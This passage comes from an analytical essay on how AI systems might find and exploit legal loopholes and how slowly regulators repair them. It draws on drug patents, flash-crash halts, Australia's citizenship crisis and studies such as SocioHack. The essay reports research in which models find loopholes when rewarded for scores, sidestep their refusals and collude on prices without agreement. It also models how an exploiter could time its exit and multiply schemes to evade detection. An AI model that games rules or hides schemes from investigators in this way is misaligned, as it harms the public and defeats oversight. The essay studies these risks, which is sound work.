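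A better strategist weakens deterrence by lowering the chance of punishment. To deter a scheme that brings in $30 million, the penalty has to exceed $150 million if the chance of punishment is 20%. If the chance is 1%, the penalty has to exceed $3 billion, which few companies could pay.

#### Who would pay for an AI's offence

An AI system owns nothing that a court could seize, so a fine would fall on the operator, or on the developer if the law made developers liable. This should work reasonably well for a large bank, which can afford the fine and replace the system. It would work badly for a shell company with $50,000, which could attempt a scheme worth millions and lose at most $50,000. Legislators could require operators to carry insurance or pay a deposit. Prison would deter less, because executives could often say truthfully that they hadn't known what the system was doing. The law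 would have to hold a particular person responsible even if that person hadn't known.

Switching off or retraining an AI is more like revoking a trader's licence than fining the trader. It prevents that system from repeating the offence but doesn't affect copies that other people run. It would deter other systems only if they considered such consequences when planning.

Building penalties into an AI's goal may not be enough to stop it from exploiting loopholes. Liu and colleagues varied the penalties in their simulated rule systems from zero to 20 times the normal level. Larger penalties delayed the first loophole, but even at the highest level the model found most of the loopholes that people had found in real life. A likely reason is that using a loophole doesn't break the rules, so it often incurs no penalty.

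### Repairs to American drug-patent law

Penalties don't help much when the conduct is legal, so the rule has to change. American drug-patent law has changed several times for this reason, and companies found new tactics after each change.

The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 made it easier to sell generics, which are cheaper copies of brand-name drugs, by no longer requiring their makers to repeat the original clinical trials. In return, brand-name companies could list their patents with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). If a generic maker claims that a listed patent is invalid or doesn't cover its copy, the brand-name company has 45 days to sue. If it does, the FDA must wait 30 months to approve the copy, unless the generic maker wins sooner.

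The FDA didn't check whether patents belonged on the list. A company could add another patent after a generic maker had applied, sue again and get another 30 months. *Testimony of The Honorable Timothy J. Muris* (2003) describes how Biovail allegedly did this with Tiazac, a blood-pressure drug. A rival had defeated Biovail in court, so the first delay was about to end. Biovail acquired the rights to a new patent, listed it and started a second delay.

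Muris was then chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law. The commission found eight drugs for which companies had listed patents late, adding four to 40 months of delay. Brand-name companies had lost all five of these disputes that courts had decided. According to slides from the consultancy NERA, repeated stays held up generic versions of the antidepressant Paxil for about 65 months.

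In July 2002 the FTC recommended allowing only one 30-month stay for each generic application. Congress adopted this limit in 2003, about five years after late listings had become noticeable. The limit did little harm to honest companies, because a single stay lasted about as long as the FDA or a court usually needed to reach a decision.

#### Payments for delay

A brand-name company could also pay a generic maker to stay out of the market. Suppose the company sells 10 million pills a month at $10 each. A generic enters the market at $7.50 a pill and takes two-thirds of the sales, in line with the figures Muris gives. The brand's monthly revenue falls from $100 million to $33 million, but the generic maker takes in only $50 million. If the brand pays its rival $60 million a month to wait, both companies are better off. Patients and insurers lose the $17 million a month they would have saved.

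The payment could hold back other rivals too. The first generic maker to challenge a patent received 180 days as the only generic seller, and the FDA couldn't approve later applicants until that period ended. If the first maker agreed to wait, the 180 days might not start. Of 20 settlements the FTC studied, 14 could have held back later applicants in this way, although Muris said the 180-day rule alone had generally not blocked them.

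The 2003 law required companies to send these agreements to the FTC, so the agency could count them but not necessarily stop them. Appeals courts began siding with the companies in 2005. The FTC counted three potential pay-for-delay agreements in the 2005 financial year and 40 in 2012.

The Supreme Court changed this in 2013. UNCTAD's *Federal Trade Commission v. Actavis Inc* (2020) explains that the court neither exempted such payments from competition law nor presumed them illegal. Judges have to weigh the effects of each agreement. Two years earlier a company could reasonably have expected to win such a case, but now it risked a long and expensive trial. The number of suspect agreements fell to 21 in 2014. The FTC reported that by 2016 only one contained the kind of payment the courts had considered, but another 14 included terms that might have been less obvious payments, and it expected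 "future variations on the same theme".

#### Tactics that Congress has not stopped

Two later tactics are still in use. In a patent thicket, a company gets so many patents on a drug that a rival has to fight dozens of disputes. In product hopping, a company moves patients to a slightly different version of a drug before generics arrive, sometimes by withdrawing the old version. Senator Cornyn's *Cornyn, Blumenthal, Grassley, Durbin Bills to Lower Drug Costs Pass Senate Judiciary* (2025) describes two bills that would limit the number of patents a company can assert over certain drugs and make abusive product hopping a competition offence.

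An earlier version of the patent bill passed a Senate committee in June 2019, according to AHA's *Bills to lower drug costs, increase competition clear Senate committee* (2019). Its supporters twice failed that year to get the full Senate's unanimous approval, which a single senator can block. Both bills passed the committee by voice vote in April 2025, as Senator Durbin (2025) announced, but Congress still hadn't enacted either in 2026. The R Street Institute's *Patent Thickets, Product Hops, and Skinny Labels* (2026) counted six bipartisan bills on drug patents pending that October.

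Some of the delay reflects real disagreement. The IP Policy Institute (2026), at the University of Akron, notes that the time from a drug's launch to its first generic has stayed at 13 to 14 years for decades, even as the number of patents grew. This is good evidence that thickets don't delay the typical generic, but an average can hide long delays for a few best-selling drugs. The R Street Institute cites a study that put the yearly cost of thickets around just five drugs at $1.8 billion to $7.6 billion.

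Another bill would presume that payments for delay are illegal. *Myths vs. Facts* (2026), by the Council for Innovation Promotion, a group that defends patent rights, objects that settlements can bring generics to market early. Generic versions of Aubagio, a multiple sclerosis drug, arrived in 2023 under settlements, although some of its patents ran until 2034. But companies rarely need to pay a rival to settle. In 2014, more than 80% of settlements included no compensation to the generic maker.

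The number of tactics in use at one time depends on how often companies invent them and how long each takes to stop:

tactics in use = new tactics per year × years to repair.

If companies find a new tactic every five years and Congress takes ten years to repair the rules each one exploits, about two tactics are in use at any time. If AI helped companies find one every six months and Congress got no faster, about 20 would eventually be in use at once.

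### Trading halts and the flash crash of 2010

Exchanges can stop losses much faster because they decide in advance when trading should stop. In October 1987, the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell almost 23% in one day. The following year, exchanges introduced automatic trading halts called circuit breakers. The Los Angeles Times article *SEC Approves New ‘Circuit Breakers’ for Stock Trading* describes a flaw in the early version, which measured falls in points rather than percentages. When a fall first triggered a halt, in October 1997, the 350-point threshold was only about 4.5% of the index. Regulators replaced the point thresholds with falls of 10%, 20% and 30%.

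On 6 May 2010 the Dow suddenly dropped to about 9% below the previous day's close, then recovered most of that sudden drop within about 20 minutes. The drop was too small to trigger a market-wide halt, but a safeguard at a Chicago exchange paused trading in the main share-index future for five seconds, and the future's price then began to recover.

Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000, because trading firms had left offers at those prices in the system, never expecting anyone to accept them. After the market closed, the exchanges and the industry's own regulator, FINRA, cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices more than 60% away from those at 2.40pm, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. They could do this because traders then had three days to exchange shares for money, and almost none had done so yet.

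The 60% limit was arbitrary, and someone who sold at 59% below the earlier price got nothing back. Many traders told regulators they worried about how the exchanges had chosen which trades to cancel, according to an extract from the official report posted on the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010). A firm that buys during a crash and sells elsewhere can lose heavily if an exchange cancels only the purchase, so uncertainty about which trades will be cancelled may drive buyers away when they are most needed.

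Regulators published preliminary findings within 12 days of the 2010 flash crash, according to *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler* (2010). Five weeks after the crash, the SEC approved a five-minute pause for any large company's shares that moved 10% within five minutes. Later changes lowered the triggers for market-wide halts to declines of 7%, 13% and 20% and shortened most halts to 15 minutes, according to WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules*. The 7% trigger halted trading four times in March 2020.

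None of these repairs required a full explanation of the crash. American prosecutors did not charge Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, until 2015. They accused him of placing huge orders that he intended to cancel and said this had contributed to the crash, though economists disagree about how much. An exchange could also halt an AI's scheme before anyone understood it, as long as the scheme moved prices sharply, but a manipulation as small as the Libor traders' would not trigger a halt.

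Legislatures cannot pause a law as quickly as an exchange can pause trading. An exchange controls its own computers, and a 15-minute pause does little harm to most traders. Suspending part of the patent or tax code would disrupt millions of lawful arrangements, and legislators would first have to agree on what to suspend. The slow procedure also protects the public, because anyone who could rewrite laws within minutes could do more damage than most schemes do.

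Quick repairs can go wrong in markets too. China introduced market-wide trading halts in January 2016. Investors rushed to sell before a halt could stop them, and trading ended early on two of the first four days. The regulator then suspended the system.

### Australia's dual-citizenship crisis

Repair is slowest when the flaw is in a constitution. Since 1901, section 44(i) of Australia's constitution has barred citizens of other countries from sitting in parliament. Citizenship often passes from parent to child under foreign law, so some members were dual citizens without knowing it. In July 2017 a lawyer in Perth discovered that Senator Scott Ludlam, who had left New Zealand as a small child, was still a citizen there. Ludlam resigned, and other members began checking their own family histories.

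Sadler and Sherburn (2025), in *Legal Zero-Days*, use the crisis as their main example of an undiscovered legal flaw that can disrupt a government as soon as someone finds it. Fifteen members eventually resigned or lost their seats, including the deputy prime minister, Barnaby Joyce, whose removal temporarily left the government without its one-seat majority. According to Sadler and Sherburn, the crisis took about 18 months to resolve.

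They exaggerate when they write that it paralysed normal government. Parliament continued to pass laws, including one that legalised same-sex marriage in December 2017. The effect was not always immediate either, since Joyce stayed in office until the High Court ruled against him in October. He won his seat back in December after giving up his New Zealand citizenship.

Nobody seems to have planned the crisis, but someone who had found the flaw earlier could have kept it secret until a close vote. Sadler and Sherburn worry that an AI could collect such flaws and reveal several at once while a government is trying to respond to an emergency.

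The clause is still in force. Changing it would require approval in a referendum by a majority of voters nationally and a majority in at least four of the six states, and Australians have approved only eight of 45 proposed amendments. Parliament instead made members declare their citizenship history, and later required candidates to do so before an election. These declarations make it less likely that another member will unexpectedly turn out to be a dual citizen.

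### What made repair fast or slow

Losses were easier to stop when there was a clear victim. California's grid operator could see that JPMorgan was collecting unusual payments at electricity customers' expense, whereas Cash WinFall's ordinary players hardly noticed their losses to the syndicates. But even a large victim may not act. The German treasury lost billions of euros to cum-ex trades for a decade after the first warning.

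Reversible transactions made it easier to recover money, but not necessarily to repair the rule. Exchanges could undo the worst trades of the flash crash within hours. Britain couldn't undo its purchases of pounds in 1992, but it abandoned its exchange rate promise in a day because the government could decide this alone. American stock exchanges also found repair easier because they needed only the SEC's approval for new trading halts. Australia's parliament needed voters' approval to change its constitutional clause, which survived even though nobody was making money from it.

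Repairs mostly took longest where people with influence profited from the flaw. Drug companies defend their patents, the Massachusetts lottery earned money from the syndicates' bets, and Medicare Advantage insurers share the overpayments with their members. Having one authority in charge didn't prevent delay in Medicare, whose administrators could have cut the overpayments further without a new law.

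## What AI systems do in tests as exploiters and as inspectors of rules

Slow repairs would matter less if officials could find flaws in rules before anyone exploited them. Several research groups have tested whether AI can find such flaws. Exploiters and inspectors have to search for them in much the same way, so most of the results are relevant to both.

### Loopholes that training uncovers

SocioHack, by Liu and colleagues, is a set of 72 simulated rule systems. The team rebuilt 32 of them from real regulations, on subjects such as insider trading and bankruptcy, but left out the amendments that had later closed known loopholes. They used those amendments as an answer key. Another 20 systems contain planted loopholes, and the last 20 have the same loopholes in invented worlds.

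The researchers trained a language model on these systems by reinforcement learning, without telling it to look for loopholes. Each round of training had four steps.

1. The model reads the rules, the scoring scheme and a list of patches, and writes a batch of plans.
2. A second AI model translates each plan into actions, works out the consequences and gives the plan a score.
3. A plan that violates a patch earns no reward. Any other plan earns half a point, or a full point if it beats the best score so far, plus up to one point for its rank within the batch. Training then makes plans like the best ones more likely.
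4. If a plan succeeded through a loophole, the system writes a patch that closes the loophole and adds it to the list.

The growing list forces the model to keep finding new tricks. In the systems based on real regulations, it rediscovered the loopholes behind 61.25% of the historical amendments, and 90.85% of its strategies matched one of them. The untrained model, sampled equally often without feedback, recovered 53.75%, so training added only 7.5 percentage points. The model was also fairly small and available for anyone to download, which suggests that finding such loopholes doesn't take superhuman skill.

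When asked to criticise the strategies it had found, the same model flagged only 37% of them as exploitative. It tended to catch those that raised obvious legal or ethical issues and miss those that relied on unclear procedures. Refusals also gave little protection, because models often refused direct requests to find loopholes but almost never refused when the task was to get a high score.

Changing the training method helped little more than the heavier penalties described earlier. The most effective change, making the model's output less random, reduced the share of amendments recovered in three of the systems from 70% to 57%. Liu and colleagues also extended training from 10 rounds to 100 in five systems. Scores mostly peaked early, but the model kept finding loopholes, including 65 in rules for airline tickets. Many later plans repeated an old trick, reworded to comply with the patches.

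The model may have remembered some of these loopholes, since the real amendments are public. In the drug-patent system, it recovered reforms in roughly the order Congress and the courts made them. Results were mixed on planted loopholes, which the model can't have remembered from real cases. In the 20 planted systems with realistic settings, the trained model found 52% of the loopholes and simple sampling found 44%, a gain about as large as on the real regulations. In the invented worlds, the trained model found 52.1% and simple sampling found 60.6%. Liu and colleagues point out that each planted system has one main loophole, which leaves less for further training to add. They found that a model trained only on the real regulations did more than 15 points better on the planted loopholes than models trained directly on the planted systems. That is evidence of a general skill, although they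 picked the best of several saved versions of the model for this comparison.

The 61% figure is not an estimate of how many profitable gaps an AI would find in today's rules. The researchers chose regulations already known to have loopholes, and the model got a score immediately after each plan. An exploiter of real tax law has neither advantage. Mistakes by the AI judge that matched strategies to amendments matter less, because it agreed with human reviewers in 93 of 100 cases.

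### Hidden flaws in statutes

Sadler and Sherburn tested models on flaws that they couldn't simply remember. In computer security, a zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about and has had no time to fix. A "legal zero-day" has to meet five conditions:

- it is a new discovery about how a law works, or how several laws interact;
- it takes effect immediately, without a lawsuit or an official's decision;
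- it comes from outside the legal system, so a disruptive new law doesn't count;
- it seriously disrupts government or another part of society;
- it takes weeks or months to fix.

In their view, Australia's dual-citizenship crisis met all five criteria. Most tax loopholes would not qualify, because the tax office can usually challenge them before they do much damage.

*Legal Zero-Days as a Novel Security Risk for AI Agents* (Diakopoulos, 2026) describes a test made up of nine puzzles from Australia, Britain, India and Brazil. Volunteer lawyers made each puzzle by changing a few words of an existing law so that an important part no longer worked. In one, slightly narrower definitions meant that the law no longer covered conduct it was supposed to forbid. Each model received the original and the altered law and had to review the changes as if for the office that drafts Australia's legislation.

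The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, found the flaw in nine of 90 attempts (10%). OpenAI's o3 came second with 6.7%. With so few puzzles, the margin of error on the best score was 13.5 points either way. Four of the puzzles were never solved by any model. The lawyers had shortened the laws, which made the flaws easier to find, but only one answer counted as correct, so a model got no credit for finding a different flaw. Sadler and Sherburn expected human experts to do much better, but give no scores for lawyers.

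These scores are from mid-2025 and are out of date. Nobody seems to have published the same test with 2026 models, but newer evidence exists about related skills. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Hacking the Law*, quotes researchers who used language models to find "a substantial number of vulnerabilities" in real German law. As far as the researchers know, nobody had recorded these before. They published only those they thought would do no serious harm.

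This is stronger evidence than a simulation, because these laws are in force and nobody planted the flaws. But an exploiter needs flaws that courts will let stand, and the same researchers say courts block most exploits by interpreting the law sensibly. It would help to know how many of the models' suggestions the researchers discarded.

Other tests suggest that models in 2026 were still unreliable at long legal tasks. Harvey's *Legal Agent Benchmark Initial Results*, from a company that sells AI to law firms, reports that the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, fully met the requirements of 7.1% of tasks. Developers have released stronger models since. The scoring was also strict, because a model failed a task if it missed a single element. If a task had 40 requirements and a model met each one 94% of the time, it would pass only about 8% of such tasks. A law firm may need every part of a document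 to be right, but someone looking for loopholes can benefit even if only eight in 100 ideas work, because they can discard the rest.

*OpenExempt* (2026) tested 13 language models on bankruptcy law. Their performance dropped sharply when a problem required a longer chain of reasoning or contained misleading statements. This weakness is a greater handicap in devising schemes that combine the laws of several countries than in finding one badly drafted definition.

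### Tax schemes

The models that devised working tax schemes in a quarter of attempts probably weren't reproducing them from memory. Blair-Stanek and colleagues removed one step at a time from known schemes and asked newer models to supply the missing step. The best model succeeded in slightly more than half of cases. The models' training data almost certainly included public descriptions of these schemes, but such descriptions leave out the details needed to use a scheme.

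Models were much worse at judging whole schemes than single steps. The researchers compared the models' grades with a tax lawyer's, using a measure that is 1 if both rank the schemes in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The best models scored 0.48 on whole schemes, while a model had scored 0.89 in an earlier check on single steps. Tax lawyers would therefore still need to sort the results of an automatic search of the tax code.

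The apparently new scheme could also fail in court, even if it complies with every specific rule. The tax lawyer gave it the top grade based on the legal texts the model had received. But US law also has a general requirement that a transaction change the taxpayer's position in some meaningful way apart from the tax saved. Courts often apply this requirement to tax shelters, and a statute has spelled it out since 2010.

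### Tactics in simulated lawsuits

A party with a weak case can also exploit the law through court procedure, by making the other side's costs unbearable. *LegalSim* (Badhe, 2025) simulates lawsuits in which programs play the plaintiff and the defendant. On each turn, a program chooses from 13 actions, such as requesting documents, filing a motion or offering to settle. Coded rules determine which actions are allowed, and a simulated judge grants motions and imposes sanctions with fixed probabilities.

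Badhe compared four programs. The pressure score combines the costs and delay a program imposes with the settlement offers it makes when its case is weak, and subtracts points for sanctions.

| Program | Average win rate | Pressure score as plaintiff | Rating from games among all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 74% | 1.3 | −97.6 |
| Language model guided by learned tactics | 57% | 1.1 | 99.6 |
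| Language model alone | 43% | 15.8 | 95.9 |
| Fixed rules | 25% | 40.0 | −97.9 |

Some programs in this simulation discovered harmful sequences of individually valid steps, such as repeated document requests mixed with settlement offers. But the program that applied the most pressure won least often.

In the table, the program trained by reinforcement learning also had the best win rate but almost the worst rating. In games among all four programs, it had an advantage only over the fixed-rules program, the opponent Badhe had trained it against. As with the chess ratings discussed earlier, a high average against weak opponents can be misleading.

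The published figures don't support Badhe's claim that stricter sanctions reliably reduced exploitation. The average pressure score was 24.6 when the judge was least inclined to punish and 25.7 when the judge was most inclined to. The simulation also isn't based on data from real courts, so it is better evidence that such tactics can emerge than of how well they would work.

The OECD's *AI-Generated Legal Advice Overwhelms Bavarian Social Courts* (2026) describes a simpler problem in real courts. People who rely on AI for legal advice are filing many unsound claims, which delay other cases. This is closer to the flooding described earlier than to clever litigation.

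### Prices that stay high without an agreement

Competition law generally forbids sellers from agreeing on prices, but each seller may independently charge a high price. This is a loophole if pricing programs can learn to avoid price wars without an agreement between their owners.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues let simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. The programs couldn't communicate and started with no knowledge of the market. They typically ended up with 70–90% of the extra profit that a monopoly would have made. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and then both gradually returned to high prices. The programs had learned to punish undercutting, which is how human cartels hold together. But they needed hundreds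 of thousands of rounds to learn this, far more than most companies could run in a real market.

Language models don't need such a long training period. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes work in which Sara Fish and colleagues tested whether language models would also keep prices above the competitive level without instructions to collude. The models did so within a few hundred rounds. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how high prices went, and some models' written plans included avoiding a price war.

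Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues used a harder test in *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026). Two sellers offered identical goods, and buyers always chose the cheaper one, so each seller had a strong reason to undercut the other. Most ordinary learning programs ended up with prices close to cost. Language models did so only in some set-ups.

- Models that saw the full history of both sellers' prices and set a new price every round kept prices high.
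- Models that saw only a summary of their own profits, and chose a range of prices for the next 25 rounds, moved towards competitive prices.
- When the researchers mixed set-ups, one model sometimes held a high price while the other repeatedly undercut it slightly. Both still charged more than cost.

A competition authority that examined only the model and its instructions could therefore miss what keeps prices high. There might be no messages like those the Libor traders sent, and no partner who could confess in return for leniency.

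Differences between sellers make high prices harder to maintain, as Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, point out. Suppose two sellers share a profit of €100,000 a month, and either could take all of it for one month by undercutting, after which neither would earn anything. If *d* is the value a seller puts on a euro next month compared with a euro now, keeping the price high is worthwhile when

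50,000 / (1 − d) > 100,000,

which means that *d* must be above 0.5. A patient seller with *d* = 0.9 values the shared profits at €500,000 and keeps its price high. An impatient one with *d* = 0.4 values them at about €83,000 and undercuts. The patient seller then has no reason to keep its own price high.

The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. Stephanie Assad and colleagues found in 2024 that in areas with two or three competing stations, profit margins rose only if all of them had adopted pricing software. There is some uncertainty because the researchers had to infer from price patterns which stations used it. Buyers paid more because the programs avoided competing, and no seller needed to outwit the others, so this kind of exploitation is possible with AI well below the moderately superhuman level.

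### Testing rules before they take effect

Legislators could run the same searches on a bill. Shapiro (2026), in *Posting Through the Singularity*, describes model checkers, programs that use logic to check software. Before releasing the software that connects Windows to devices such as printers, Microsoft used one to find errors in it. A model checker needs an exact statement of what the program must never do. Laws seldom come with such a statement, and legislators often vote for the same bill for different reasons.

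*Can AI expose tax loopholes?* partly avoids this problem by comparing companies that do the same business. The researchers simulated a multinational that sells in the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and Ireland, and had a program try thousands of ways to arrange its subsidiaries. Sales were the same in every complete arrangement, so profits after tax should have been nearly the same, but some arrangements were far more profitable. The program then checked which legal provisions appeared unusually often in the profitable arrangements, and this pointed to the Dutch part of the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich".

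An inspector could use this method without knowing what a loophole would look like. But the researchers already knew the scheme and had chosen the provisions that made it possible, so the search was much easier than it would be in a complete tax code.

Governments have started to test rules in this way. In September 2025 the British government announced an AI tool that looks for weaknesses in new policies before fraudsters can exploit them. It said the tool cut the time needed to identify fraud risks by 80% in early tests, but that figure doesn't show how many real weaknesses the tool finds or misses. In Germany, the TUM Legal Tech Group at the Technical University of Munich works with ministries and has a project on using AI to draft tax law.

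Such testing would help more if exploiters missed the same flaws as inspectors. Suppose a bill has ten loopholes and one search has a 61% chance of finding each, the rate in SocioHack. Inspectors would find about six, and would have less than a 1% chance of finding all ten. If misses are random, an exploiter who ran the same search would find two or three of the remaining four. But the inspectors could search again, and three independent searches would find about 94% of the loopholes.

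The misses are probably not random, because some flaws are harder to find than others. Repeating the search would then remove the flaws that a widely available model can find and leave those that need a better one. An exploiter with a moderately better private model would still have some flaws to find, but everyone else would have far fewer.

Developers could also make models less willing to help exploiters. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) suggests adapting methods of legal interpretation, including reading a rule in light of its purpose, to guide how AI systems make decisions. That could discourage a system from using loopholes on its own initiative, but it would do little to stop an operator who retrains a downloadable model to ignore a rule's purpose.

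### What supervisors and auditors do with AI

Most AI in government offices looks for people who break the rules, not for flaws in the rules. The clearest results are against simple fraud. The US Treasury said machine learning had helped it recover $1 billion from cheque fraud in the year to September 2024. The IRS, the American tax authority, has used AI since 2023 to help choose which large partnerships to audit. However, audits still need people, and the IRS lost about a quarter of its staff in the first half of 2025.

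False alarms take up much of an inspector's time. Suppose that 1% of a million tax returns are abusive, and a program flags 90% of the abusive returns and 2% of the honest ones. It would flag 9,000 abusive returns and 19,800 honest ones, so more than two-thirds of the flagged returns would be honest. A tax office that acts on a false alarm can ruin an innocent person, whereas an exploiter who follows up a bad idea loses some time. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly based on a program's risk scores for applicants, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

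In May 2025 Medicare's administrators announced that they would audit all roughly 550 eligible Medicare Advantage contracts every year, instead of about 60. They planned to use software to flag diagnoses that patients' records don't support, and to increase the number of people checking those records from 40 to about 2,000.

Four months later, a federal judge in Texas struck down the rule the administrators had relied on to apply a sample's error rate to an insurer's whole contract. Suppose auditors check 200 of an insurer's 100,000 members and find an average overpayment of $500. They could recover $50 million by applying that average to all the members, but only $100,000 from the records they checked. Better software can't make up for that difference in legal power. These audits also can't recover the extra payments for illnesses that are real and properly recorded, because those payments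 follow the rules.

Market supervisors have used automated surveillance for much longer than most tax offices have. FINRA uses machine learning to look for manipulation across several American exchanges. It isn't clear whether AI contributed to the quick discovery of Prrsaar Sampada's trades in India. Supervisors publish little about how many schemes their systems miss. A supervisor could measure this by planting fake manipulations in old trading records and counting how many its software finds, much as Sadler and Sherburn planted flaws in laws.

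### Who gains more from the same models

Exploiters and inspectors can rent most of the same models. Private firms can usually adopt them faster, but a tax office sees everyone's returns, so it can notice when 300 companies suddenly start using the same obscure provision, even if no model has identified it as a loophole.

An exploiter can often act on a finding by itself, by changing its own contracts or bids, while an inspector usually has to persuade somebody else to act. Blair-Stanek and colleagues gave all 36 of their tax schemes to researchers at the IRS and published only five. The IRS can challenge a scheme in court or put it on its public list of abusive transactions, but only Congress can change the statute it exploits.

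Even listing a scheme has become slower. In 2016, the IRS used a simple notice to list a scheme involving inflated deductions for promises not to develop land. Since 2022, courts have ruled that the IRS must ask the public for comments before listing a scheme. It proposed new rules to list the same scheme in December 2022 and finished them in October 2024.

Software makers can fix flaws much faster than legislatures can. Google's security researchers usually give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish the details, and many programs install the fix automatically. Congress took about five years, 20 times as long, to limit repeated stays on generic drugs. Software makers can also prepare a fix in secret, whereas a parliament usually has to debate a change in public, which reveals the loophole while it is still open.

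Governments can reduce this disadvantage. When Britain announces a change to close a tax loophole, the change often applies from that day, although parliament passes it months later. Since 2013 Britain has also had a general rule against abusive tax arrangements, which can apply to schemes nobody had thought of when parliament passed it. Both measures make the law less predictable for honest taxpayers, so governments use them sparingly.

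These delays support Schneier's view that existing law poses a greater danger than new bills. If AI found 1,000 loopholes in existing tax law and a legislature could close 50 a year, the last would stay open for 20 years. Inspectors would have to decide which to close first, and an exploiter who could guess their priorities would choose loopholes likely to be closed late.

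## An estimate of what a moderately better strategist could take

The past cases supply enough numbers for a rough estimate. Suppose a scheme earns *g* a year and has a detection rate of *h*. If the rate never changes, the scheme runs for 1/*h* years on average, so

expected net take = (g / h) × (1 − r),

where *r* is the share recovered, including any penalties. The inputs that follow are assumptions informed by the cases, not measurements of what an AI can do.

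A scheme that earns $200 million a year and has a 15% chance of being detected each year, the rate economists often use for cartels, lasts 6.7 years on average and takes about $1.3 billion, before subtracting any money recovered. If a moderately superhuman strategist earned 50% more from the same opportunity and cut the detection rate by a third, it would earn $300 million a year for an average of ten years, or $3 billion. This is 2.25 times as much, because the two advantages multiply. The higher earnings are plausible for a trader, since a 20% better forecast raised profits by 44% in the earlier price-impact example, but the lower detection rate is a guess.

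The formula assumes that the exploiter continues until somebody stops it, but a good strategist would quit earlier. Another year brings in *g* but puts everything taken so far at risk, so the exploiter should stop once it has taken g / (h × r). If the authorities would demand 3.3 times the gains, as they did from JPMorgan, the $200 million scheme should stop after two years. It would then make about $180 million on average, whereas continuing until discovery would lose about $3 billion. This works only if nobody discovers the scheme after it ends, and electronic records make later discovery more likely.

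### Many schemes at once

An AI could run many schemes at once. If it runs *N* identical ones, they earn N × g a year in total, and investigators first expose one at a rate of N × h.

If exposing one scheme exposes them all, the expected total is (N × g) / (N × h), which is still g/h. Ten schemes would earn $2 billion a year but last only eight months on average, for the same total of $1.3 billion. The exploiter gets the money sooner, which helps if a patch might soon close the opportunity. If the schemes are unconnected, exposing one doesn't end the others, and the expected total is N × g/h, or $13.3 billion.

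Most real cases probably lie in between. Let *q* be the chance that exposing one scheme leads investigators to all the others. However many schemes are still running, they earn g/h between them, on average, before the next exposure. The expected total is therefore

(g / h) × (1 − (1 − q)^N) / q.

| Chance that exposing one exposes all | Total from 10 schemes | Total from 100 schemes |
|---|---|---|
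| 0% | $13.3 billion | $133 billion |
| 1% | $12.7 billion | $85 billion |
| 10% | $8.7 billion | $13.3 billion |
| 50% | $2.7 billion | $2.7 billion |
| 100% | $1.3 billion | $1.3 billion |

Investigators can make a large difference even if they connect schemes only occasionally. With a 10% chance of connecting them, 100 schemes yield no more than ten unconnected ones would, and adding more gains almost nothing.

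### How well investigators connect schemes

Cartel investigators have had some success in using one case to find others. In 2004 the US Department of Justice was investigating more than 50 suspected international cartels, and over half of those investigations had begun with leads from a separate market. Its staff checked which other products a guilty executive had priced and who had mentored that executive. They also asked witnesses under oath about collusion in other markets. An investigation of lysine, an animal-feed additive, led to one of citric acid and then, in turn, to investigations of three more chemicals.

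The department concluded that each new investigation had a better than even chance of uncovering a second cartel. That doesn't quite follow, because a few investigations can supply most of the leads. The vitamin inquiry alone uncovered collusion in 12 markets. The figure also leaves out the connections investigators missed.

*Detecting and Deterring Cartel Activity Through an Effective Leniency Program* (Hammond, 2000) describes a vitamin cartel that investigators nearly missed. In 1997 the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche admitted fixing the price of citric acid, paid $14 million and promised to cooperate. Investigators told the company that they were also looking at vitamins, and interviewed two executives who worked in both businesses. The executives denied knowing of any vitamin cartel, but the company kept leading one until it was exposed about two years later. Hoffmann-La Roche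 then paid a $500 million fine.

A strategist might even exploit these connections by forming a cartel as a decoy. *Antitrust Leniency with Multiproduct Colluders* (Marx, Mezzetti and Marshall, 2015) models a programme that punishes companies more heavily for failing to confess to their other cartels. In the model, this can make a conviction more likely in the first market investigated but less likely in later ones. A company could therefore form a "sacrificial" cartel in a minor product and confess to it to protect a more valuable cartel. The economists predicted this from their model and did not observe it. But some companies have taken part in many cartels. European decisions from 2001 to 2012 found Roche colluding in 13 products and BASF in 11.

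Public benefit offices have more trouble connecting cases. *Combating Fraud* (Bagdoyan, 2026), testimony for the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), mentions a state agency that may not share information about claimants with other programmes in the same state. The Department of Labor OIG's *COVID-19* (2025) reports that $29 billion in pandemic unemployment benefits went to people who had claimed in more than one state. Although this pattern should be easy to check, states had confirmed only 25% of the money as fraud in a sample of 181 such claimants. The rest may include both honest claims and fraud that the states failed to establish.

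### Copies of one model

Copies of the same AI share habits, so they may be easier to link to one another than separate human criminals are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) explains that earlier research showed that institutions using the same model all make the same errors. An investigator who found an odd sequence of orders in one account could then search every other account for it.

But similar methods don't prove that the schemes have the same operator. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that separately trained models often give strikingly similar answers, and that nobody can call this agreement excessive without first deciding how much agreement to expect from independent models. Unrelated exploiters may choose the same loophole because it pays best. Matching their methods could therefore help investigators close 100 schemes without showing who should repay the money.

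Shared errors can also help the exploiter. If 100 benefit offices screened claims with the same model, a false claim that got past one would probably get past the others.

### Why the totals would be lower

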